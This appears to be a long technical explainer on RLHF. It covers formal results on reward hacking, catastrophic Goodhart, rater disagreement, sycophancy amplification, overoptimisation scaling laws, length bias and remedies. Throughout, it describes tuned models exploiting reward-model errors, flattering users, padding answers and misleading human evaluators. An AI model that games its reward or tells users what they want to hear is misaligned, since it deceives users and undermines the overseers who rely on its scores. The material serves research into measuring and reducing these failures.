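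Tuning doesn't need the constant, but without it you cannot tell from the scores whether any reply is good. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 could belong to three excellent answers or three dangerous ones. A developer who wants the product to warn users when it has no good answer needs other data, such as ratings on an absolute scale.

More data would not expose the mistake in C either. C scores 3 because raters choose it over B 88% of the time, so adding raters who miss the same mistake would leave the score about the same.

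### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A reward that stands in for what people really want is a *proxy*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when optimising one can backfire. A score r and a true worth v are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, q and q′, for which:

average r under q < average r under q′, but average v under q > average v under q′

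The untuned model and the policy at β = 1 are such a pair, because the score rises from 0.6 to 2.0 while true worth falls from 0.300 to 0.238.

Skalse and colleagues proved that it is almost impossible to rule out hacking when the policy is free to vary. Suppose the set of policies includes some policy and every policy close enough to it (that is, it contains an open set). Then r and v are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

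The proof uses the fact that both averages are weighted sums. With three replies, each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C". Policies with the same average score lie on a straight line, and the lines for different scores are parallel. The same is true of average worth, but its lines usually run at a different angle. Where the two sets of lines cross, moving in some direction always raises the score and lowers the worth. For a single prompt, the only useful exception is a score that equals a positive multiple of true worth plus a constant.

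That standard is very strict. Suppose the true worths of A, B and C were 0, 1 and 3.1, and the reward model was wrong only about C, which it scored at 3. Always writing B would have a score of 1 and a worth of 1. Writing C 33% of the time and A otherwise would have an average score of 0.99 and an average worth of 1.023. The two rankings disagree, so the pair is hackable, even though the loss would be small.

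It does not help to consider only policies with nearly the best score, policies that are almost deterministic, or policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model, because each of these sets also contains open sets.

The results differ when only a finite set of policies is considered. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is whether to clean each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. They claimed that every finite set of policies has some unhackable proxy besides the trivial and equivalent ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the claim by adding a condition. The condition fails, for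 example, if all the policies are mixtures of the same two.

A language model chooses its tokens at random, so its policies do not form a short list. They do not quite fit the theorem either, because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts and cannot reach every nearby policy. But hacking requires only one change to the policy that raises the score and lowers the worth, and a model with billions of parameters can change in a great many ways. Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and that developers should validate a tuned policy before deploying it. They also stressed that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, since training may never come near the two policies that the score ranks in the wrong order.

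*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what a developer would worry about. The proxy must correlate with true reward under the base policy (the policy before tuning), and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than it was under that policy. In the three-reply example, the correlation is 0.29, and hacking begins when β drops below 1.44. One drawback is that the definition does not count a policy at β = 2 as hacking, even though true reward is already past its peak.

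### Rare, enormous errors

The KL penalty should limit the damage by keeping the policy close to the reference model, where the reward model is most reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when it can. They wrote the score as U = V + X, where V is true worth and X is the reward model's error. What matters is how quickly large errors become rare among the reference model's outputs. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

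exp(a × t) × chance(X > t) → infinity as t grows, for every a > 0

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scores of the reference model's outputs are heavy-tailed, a policy can exceed any target average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

Suppose a reply from the reference model has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, so one reply in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such replies 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average score by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that instead writes replies scoring above a million, once in every 100,000 replies, also raises the average by at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003. With a light tail, such as a chance of exp(−t), either change would raise the average score by about 10 with a divergence of about 10.

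If true worth is light-tailed, the enormous scores come from the error, and the policy's replies are no better on average than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Picking replies by score fails in much the same way under slightly stronger assumptions, including that error and worth are independent. As the minimum score for selection rises, the average worth of the selected replies eventually returns to the average before selection.

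The paper also shows that if worth and error are independent and both light-tailed, and worth has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes average true worth grow without limit. The formal theorem leaves out independence, but the discussion lists it as an assumption. Independence is a strong assumption. In the three-reply example, none of the errors (0, 0 and 3) is enormous, but tuning still ruins the policy because the only nonzero error falls on a worthless reply.

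Making the reward model right on average isn't enough either. Kwa and colleagues imagine one whose errors average zero at every level of quality and occur only on middling replies. If the errors are large enough, nearly all the highest scores go to middling replies that were overrated by chance.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of thousands of random and model-written texts mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Writing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. These were small models, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The theorem proves only that bad policies exist, and Kwa and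 colleagues thought that ordinary training would probably not end up at one. Their evidence suggests that catastrophic Goodhart is a less pressing risk than modest errors concentrated on bad replies.

### One score for people who disagree

People can also value the same reply differently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its users' choices. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but most users come from wealthier families and would rather read about something else.

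Let 80% of users be high-income, as in one version of the example, and give the replies some worths:

| Reply | Worth to high-income users (80%) | Worth to low-income users (20%) | Average worth | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the Pell Grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Gives essay advice | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

The grant reply is worth more than twice as much on average, but it loses four comparisons out of five. The reward model therefore scores the essay reply higher by log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. If the reference model wrote each reply half the time, the tuned policy would mention the grant 20% of the time at β = 1, 6% at β = 0.5, and about once in a million replies at β = 0.1.

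With more than two replies, the reward model does not simply follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a quantity from the theory of voting:

r(a) > r(b) exactly when a's average chance of winning, over all the alternatives, is higher than b's

The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the replies, and a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score. It implies that the ranking depends on which other replies raters see. For example, raters might also see four more replies that every student likes less than the grant reply, but that low-income students like more than the essay reply. The grant reply would then win 84% of its comparisons on average and the essay reply would still win 80%, so the grant reply would move ahead although no student has changed their mind. Borda counting also gives raters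 a reason to misreport their preferences, because ranking a strong rival last can help their favourite.

Even when people disagree, the reward model ranks replies by average worth if people's departures from that average are independent of each other and follow the same distribution for every reply. Ordinary noise may meet these conditions, but low-income students' need for the grant clearly doesn't.

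No algorithm can always recover average worth from such comparisons. If the 10 in the table were a 2, the grant reply's average worth would fall to 0.4, below that of essay advice. Every student would still make the same choice, so the algorithm would receive identical data and give the same answer, which would be wrong in one of the two cases. It is also debatable whether to favour the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count tends to reduce their influence.

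### How much average worth can be lost

In the grant example, each student always picks the reply that is worth more to them. Gölz and colleagues assumed instead that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry formula, so people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. Each reply has a worth u between 0 and 1 to each person, who chooses a over b with probability σ(s × (u(a) − u(b))). The larger s is, the more reliably people choose the reply worth more to them. At s = 5, someone choosing between replies worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

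*Distortion*, a term from social choice theory, is the best achievable average worth divided by the average worth that a method delivers, for the least favourable population. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

This equals 1.08 at s = 1 and 2.53 at s = 5, where even the best method can guarantee only 39% of the available average worth.

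The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens, so a very strong preference counts for little more than a fairly strong one. Suppose that 2.5% of people value one reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that reply at 0 and all the others at 0.01. At s = 5, every comparison splits almost evenly. The minority's favourite has about 2.5 times the average value of any other reply, but the data do not distinguish it.

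Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion for large s is at least about s, twice this minimum, and with one it can grow exponentially in s. The same results hold for DPO in this analysis. The exponential case arises when most of the comparisons raters see include a reply that the reference model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the rest, and the KL limit then restricts the policy to two replies that the reward model has ranked in the wrong order. InstructGPT's raters mostly compared outputs from models similar to the reference model, so such an extreme mismatch between the compared replies and the reference model's may be unusual. Gölz and colleagues left open how large RLHF's distortion can get when there is no mismatch.

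The analysis assumes that a value of 1 means as much for one person as for another, which cannot be tested using comparisons. It also covers one prompt at a time, while a real reward model generalises across prompts. Each contractor makes many comparisons, so linking each person's choices might reveal more about who feels strongly, but the developer would have to keep records of who chose what.

### How tuning amplifies a small bias

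Raters can also share a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the case of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Suppose a user states something false, and the reference model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. Raters favour the agreeing reply only slightly, choosing it in 52% of comparisons, so its score is higher by log(0.52 / 0.48), or 0.08. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of agreeing by 2.23, so the tuned policy agrees 49% of the time.

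Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for how tuning changes the average of any feature g of the replies. In the notation used here, it is:

change in average g = covariance of g(y) and exp(r(y) / β) under the reference model, divided by Z

The covariance is positive when replies with more of the feature tend to have larger multipliers. For very weak tuning, the change is approximately the covariance of g with the score, divided by β. The formula also explains the table for A, B and C. The covariance between true worth and score is 0.12, so weak tuning helps. At β = 1, the exponential gives C far more weight, and the covariance between true worth and the multiplier is −0.212. Dividing this by Z = 3.424 gives the drop of 0.062, from 0.300 to 0.238.

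Tuning increases sycophancy if agreeing replies have a higher average multiplier than correcting ones. Strong tuning can make corrections less common even when their average score is higher, if a few agreeing replies score extremely well. The result also depends on the reference model's confidence. A model that agreed with the false statement only 1% of the time would do so 2.2% of the time after the same tuning.

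The formula describes the ideal tuned policy, which PPO only approximates. A similar formula holds exactly for best-of-n sampling. Shapira and colleagues also proved that a single measure of the raters' bias determines whether the learned reward favours agreement. In their experiments, agreeing and correcting replies often received different rewards, and these differences shifted the policy's behaviour in every setup.

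### Proposed remedies

Developers can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, because a bounded score has no heavy tail. A cap cannot help with a small error like the 3-point one on C. It also removes real information when the stakes vary widely. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an automated stock trader, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if its reward were the same for all large losses.

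Another approach is to find and correct the errors that tuning exploits. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a hand-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. People compare what the tuned policy does with what a reference policy does. Where the hand-written reward conflicts with their choices, training mainly lowers scores that were too high instead of raising others. The method needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, but they tested it on sequential decision problems such as driving, not on language models. It also depends on raters noticing what is wrong, so if they overlooked the mistake in C, its score would not be corrected.

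To limit sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of replies that agree with a false claim. They derived the smallest correction that keeps such agreement from becoming more common than before tuning. In the example above, the correction would be 0.08, which would return the policy's rate of agreement to 30%. To apply it, the developer needs a reliable way to tell that the user's claim is false and that the reply endorses it. The correction also doesn't remove the sycophancy already present in the reference model.

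To address hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed, and the developer can tune towards the low end. They tested this on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to get round safety training. Using the low end of the range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts fell from 68% to 66%. But the method only flags disagreement and favours caution. It cannot recover average worth, and caution would not help low-income students if the grant reply is the one people disagree about.

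*Nash learning from human feedback* does not rely on a single score. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, averaged over everyone, against any other policy within the KL limit. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion matches the minimum, regardless of which pairs raters compared. At s = 5, this guarantees only 39% of the available worth. The guarantee covers the population as a whole, so the policy can serve a small group badly.

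Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list, even when groups overlap. Their policy gives different replies to different groups. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite reply, the loss for that group can almost disappear. In a small test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The method needs more comparisons as the smallest group's share of users shrinks.

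The developer must also choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, both during training and whenever the product replies. Brodkey and colleagues suggest using data that account-based chatbots already store, such as custom instructions and saved memories. To serve low-income students better, the developer of the admissions chatbot would have to find out or infer each student's family income.

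## Controlled experiments on optimising too hard against a reward model

If the theory is right, harder tuning should keep raising the reward model's score long after the outputs start to get worse. To test this, researchers need policies tuned to different strengths and a measure of output quality that wasn't used in the tuning. Human ratings are the most convincing measure, but collecting them is slow and expensive, so most experiments use a second, larger reward model instead.

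### People judging over-tuned summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) ran the test with human raters. The OpenAI team tuned language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They tuned a range of policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and raters compared the resulting summaries with ones written by the posts' own authors. Light tuning improved the summaries. With heavier tuning, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

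The reward model was still a better target than the standard automatic measure, ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. When the researchers used each measure to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries, the quality of those picked using ROUGE peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

Stiennon and colleagues also looked for errors that tuning could exploit. They added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summaries higher than the originals 66% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion did so 25% of the time. The larger model did worse on another test, scoring a post's title written twice above the same title written once 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

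### A reward model in place of people

Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a model. The researchers treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the *gold* reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, preferring the higher-scoring reply in each pair. The researchers trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by PPO or best-of-n, and scored its replies with the gold model along the way, without using those scores in the optimisation.

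One riddle from their results shows what happens as n grows. The proxy here had only 12 million parameters.

| Replies to choose from | The proxy's choice for "What is full of holes but still holds water?" | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

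Single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gold score, measured from where it started, is then approximately:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes the early gain and b how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. Both constants are fitted to the data separately for each method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at 2.72 times that distance.

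The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each point on the curve corresponds to a number of replies, n. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 replies. The whole gain disappears at d = 4, a divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million. Best-of-n over-optimises slowly because each further increase in d requires many more replies.

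Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held at n = 60,000. This is a much stronger test than fitting a curve to existing data. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the very start of training. They kept it because the alternatives they tried without this flaw predicted later results less well or needed an extra constant.

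PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared them by proxy score, and PPO reached a somewhat higher gold score at its peak. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human judges, who rated the two methods' summaries about equally at the same average reward, although PPO had moved further from the reference model. A developer who knows a safe KL limit for one method therefore knows little about what limit is safe for another.

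Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, a hardly changed as the proxy grew, while b fell smoothly, so larger proxies mainly delayed and softened the decline. A larger policy gained less from tuning because it started from a higher level, but the 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one. This is evidence against the worry that a more capable policy will exploit the proxy's errors sooner. However, the researchers compared only two policy sizes, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

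DPO has no separate reward model, but it can also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods of this kind, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is better than the evidence for that particular formula.

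### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models, whatever their size, did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training once on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss from 0.693, the value for random guessing, to only 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. More data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect.

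Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed a scaling law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested each on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies per prompt and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached. This peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

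This growth is very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, if the pattern held that far. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well (explaining 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%), and on that curve the next equal step would take about 150 million comparisons. Nobody is going to collect either number of ratings from people.

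The explanation Aouad and colleagues offer is that tuning resembles picking the best of many random draws. If the true worth of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, their theorem limits the gain in average worth to:

s × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all replies that would be relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of m draws from a bell curve grows roughly as √(2 log m). If p is one in a thousand and there are 300,000 comparisons, the second term is 6.4, so the limit stops rising once K passes 6.4. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise that threshold by only about 0.7.

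Unlike Gao and colleagues' curves, this gives developers a rule for how hard to tune, which is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. But the theory assumes that the value of each reply is independent of the others, while a real reward model generalises from one reply to similar ones. The experiments also covered only choosing and reweighting replies from a fixed model, not training a policy.

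### Longer answers

Gold scores show that a policy has gone wrong, but not what it learned to do. A large part of what many early chatbots learned was to write more. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in score came from length alone. They tuned Llama 7B models with PPO on three public datasets: WebGPT, with people's ratings of answers to general questions; Stack, with upvotes on technical questions and answers; and RLCD, with machine-made preferences on conversations.

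The researchers sorted replies into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each band before and after tuning, to see whether answers of the same length had improved. Scores rose mostly because the replies got longer.

| Dataset | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate over the untuned model, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
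|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The last column comes from a control in which the researchers removed the reward model and rewarded the policy only for getting close to a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The resulting policies did about as well as the ones trained on preferences.

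Simulated raters built on OpenAI's models judged these contests, and they may favour long answers. That bias can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight untuned WebGPT answers gave 141 tokens on average and won only 48% of the time, while training on length gave 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty improved the answers by stopping the policy from reaching the target length with repetitive filler. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD but barely changed on Stack.

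Length isn't always a fault, since a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, length accounted for about a third of their largest tuned model's advantage over one trained only on example summaries. After the researchers adjusted for length, people still preferred the tuned model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. However, the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

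Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to the reward models. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs, only a mild imbalance. But the reward models learned little from most pairs, and those they ranked confidently were mostly pairs in which the longer answer was preferred. When they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher.

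Correcting for length during tuning had limited success. Penalising long answers made training fail on two of the three datasets. On the third, RLCD, it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy then won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary tuned policy. Balancing the preference data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, worked very well on Stack. Answers became shorter than before tuning, and the policy beat the ordinary one 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still followed length almost as closely as before.

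*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also reports that adding a length correction to methods like DPO changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop over-optimisation, which may even have become worse. With the correction in place, a policy can still exploit errors unrelated to length.

### Does a more accurate reward model make a better policy?

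The usual way to test a reward model is to run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of paired outputs with known preferences, and count how often it scores the preferred output higher. This takes little compute because it needs no tuning, but the result may not predict the quality of a tuned policy. Singhal and colleagues' attempts to fix length bias provide a small test of whether it does, because they measured the accuracy of each altered reward model and then tuned a policy against it.

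| Reward model | Accuracy on Stack | Policy's win rate over the standard one | Accuracy on RLCD | Policy's win rate over the standard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.0% | 50% | 80.0% | 50% |
| Balanced for length | 61.9% | 57% | 73.1% | 44% |
| Trained on extra pairs with one off-topic answer | 72.6% | 58% | 80.0% | 44% |
| Trained on about half the pairs, selected by confidence | 59.5% | 44% | 77.2% | 50% |

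On Stack, the length-balanced reward model was 8 points less accurate than the standard one but produced a better policy. On RLCD, two equally accurate reward models produced policies of clearly different quality. Eight rows of results from small models and simulated judges can't settle the question, but they show that a developer who picked the most accurate reward model could end up with a worse product.

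One reason is that a benchmark can share the bias of the training data. If longer answers won 60% of the comparisons in both, a reward model that has learned to prefer length gets credit for that preference. Another is that tuning changes the outputs the reward model has to judge. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with raters on 71% of pairs written by a model trained only on examples, but on 62% of those written by a policy tuned with human feedback. Some of that fall reflects harder choices, since agreement among the raters also fell, from 69% to 60%.

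A reward model's test performance gives some indication of how well it will hold up under optimisation, especially when the models being compared differ a lot. Gao and colleagues studied proxy reward models that ranged a thousandfold in size. They found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under best-of-n sampling, even if one was larger and the other was trained on more data.

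Work on generative reward models in 2026 also shows that an accurate measure can fail once a model is trained against it. Wang and colleagues needed an automatic way to reward a reward model for giving sound critiques. They considered recall, the share of the human critic's main points that also appear in the model's critique, and F1, which also takes into account how many of the model's own points match the human's. With their chosen grading model, GPT-5 mini, both measures correctly classified 42 of 49 hand-checked critiques. In training, however, recall tended to cause reward hacking, so the researchers used F1. The definition of recall suggests why. Adding a point to a critique can never lower recall, so training on it can favour critiques that list as many complaints as possible. A benchmark of critiques written before training would not expose this, because the critiques would come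 from models that had not yet been rewarded for padding.

Asking an AI model directly whether a critique was sound worked worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 36 of the 49 critiques without a human critique for comparison, and 45 when it compared their main points with the human's. GPT-5 mini correctly judged only 24 without the human critique. An AI judge's explanations still need to be checked against something people provide.

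### Ensembles, constraints and fresh ratings

A developer can train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and combine their scores. If the developer takes the lowest score, the policy can exploit an output only if every model overrates it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) credits Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues with showing that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of their 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Combining scores tends to cancel out errors that the models do not share, but not errors in the ratings, because every model has learned from the same raters.

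Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that a larger penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much like stopping it early. They therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments, though PPO's clipping still limited each update. They cautioned that the result might depend heavily on the training settings. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty and got policies that won only 43% to 45% of comparisons with policies trained with the usual penalty. Answers on WebGPT shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but most of the remaining gain in score still came from length.

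Miao and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too broad because it discourages any unusual choice of tokens, good or bad. Their reward model compresses each reply into an internal summary before scoring it. It is trained to keep information that predicts the rater's choice and discard the rest. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the summaries of replies that exploited the reward model were outliers, far from those of the reference model's replies. During tuning, the researchers penalised that distance instead of the change in token probabilities. They also used it to measure the share of replies so unusual that fewer than 1% of the reference model's replies should be that far out. A developer can monitor this share during training and stop when it climbs well above 1%.

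The tuned policies did better with the new reward model than with a standard one, and better still with the distance penalty. However, GPT-4 both judged those comparisons and identified which replies counted as reward hacking, so any fault it overlooked would be missing from both results. The compression is also trained to keep information that predicts raters' choices, even when that information reflects a bias. If raters do pick longer answers more often, the model would be trained to keep information about length.

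**Fresh ratings.** Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should help more, because they cover the outputs that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues worked out how much, by assuming that each new reward model follows the same curve. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds then adds this to the final gold score:

b × d × log k

Four rounds would add 1.39 × b × d. This figure comes from the fitted curve, not from an experiment. The rounds would reduce only the loss described by b. Ordinary noise in the reward model would remain, and would still make the early gain smaller than the proxy predicts.

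Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested repeated feedback, though not on language. Their repair method, which gathers new comparisons in every round, matched or beat every alternative. A program generated the labels from the known true reward. Wang and colleagues had a related problem with the model they trained to predict the quality of critiques. It became less accurate as the generative reward model's writing style changed, so they kept retraining it on new critiques. They didn't need to hire anyone for this because they compared the new critiques with human ones they already had. However, an existing human critique can only identify faults in the two replies its author saw.

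### What a gold model cannot show about people

In an experiment with a gold model, the only mismatch is between the gold scores and the proxy's imitation of them. In real training, what raters choose can also differ from what they actually want. Gao and colleagues call the absence of this second mismatch the main limitation of their work. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. The raters judged what they could see, so even a reward model that reproduced their ratings perfectly would have led to the same behaviour.

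For the riddle, the gold model scored the pothole, chosen from 30,000 replies, at 0.55 and the sponge, chosen from 10, at 0.48. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it counts the pothole as the better answer, although anyone who knows the riddle would choose the sponge.

Gold models are also too consistent. The labels from Gao and colleagues' model never contradicted each other, and they reflected a single set of preferences, whereas a group of raters has many. Aouad and colleagues added noise by drawing each label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 34% of them, and the slow growth with data persisted. But those reversals were independent of each other, so more data could average them out, unlike errors that people share, such as a preference for longer answers.

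The models may also be too similar. Gao and colleagues used a gold model, proxies and policies all from the GPT-3 family, and warned that correlations between reward models might keep their results from applying to people. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model built on Llama and proxies built on Qwen, which weakens that objection but doesn't remove it.

Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall in human ratings, so the general shape does not depend on using a gold model, though the position of the peak might. A developer who tunes until a gold score stops rising has found the best policy according to that gold model. If the raters who trained it favoured flattery, the experiment would record more flattery as an improvement.

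## Studies of what human raters reward

InstructGPT's contractors usually agreed with one another, and OpenAI had screened them for agreement with its own researchers. This agreement doesn't show that their ratings were right, because people who agree are often wrong when the work is hard to check.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had ten computing and electronics students judge whether model-written programs worked. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, different students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If the students had made their mistakes independently, the correlation between their verdicts would have been just 0.24 (0.49 squared). Many of them must therefore have made the same mistakes. In a pilot, evaluators typically tried two or three simple inputs,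 which would not reveal a program that fails only on difficult ones.

Developers try to steer raters with written instructions. According to Lambert, the developer and the data company agree on detailed documents that set priorities and cover awkward cases. Instructions can change what a model learns. OpenAI asked raters to reward humility, which is probably why InstructGPT hedged about the pumpkin. But instructions cover only the faults that somebody thought to write down. Lambert says that labelling criteria often leave out sycophancy, and he describes another bias, in which the opening of a reply influences the rater's choice too much.

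Outside researchers have little data for measuring how much the wording of instructions to raters matters. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had published its full human preference data together with its collection methods. The closest available test is to compare public datasets whose raters had different instructions, but the raters and prompts also differ between those datasets.

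### A preference for agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known analysis of sycophancy in preference data. It used 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic collected. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being preferred, all else being equal.

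The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, almost as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters (about 72%). No single feature changed the chance that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though truthfulness also helped. Matching preferences covers much more than flattery. For example, it includes giving a vegetarian recipe to a user who asked for one.

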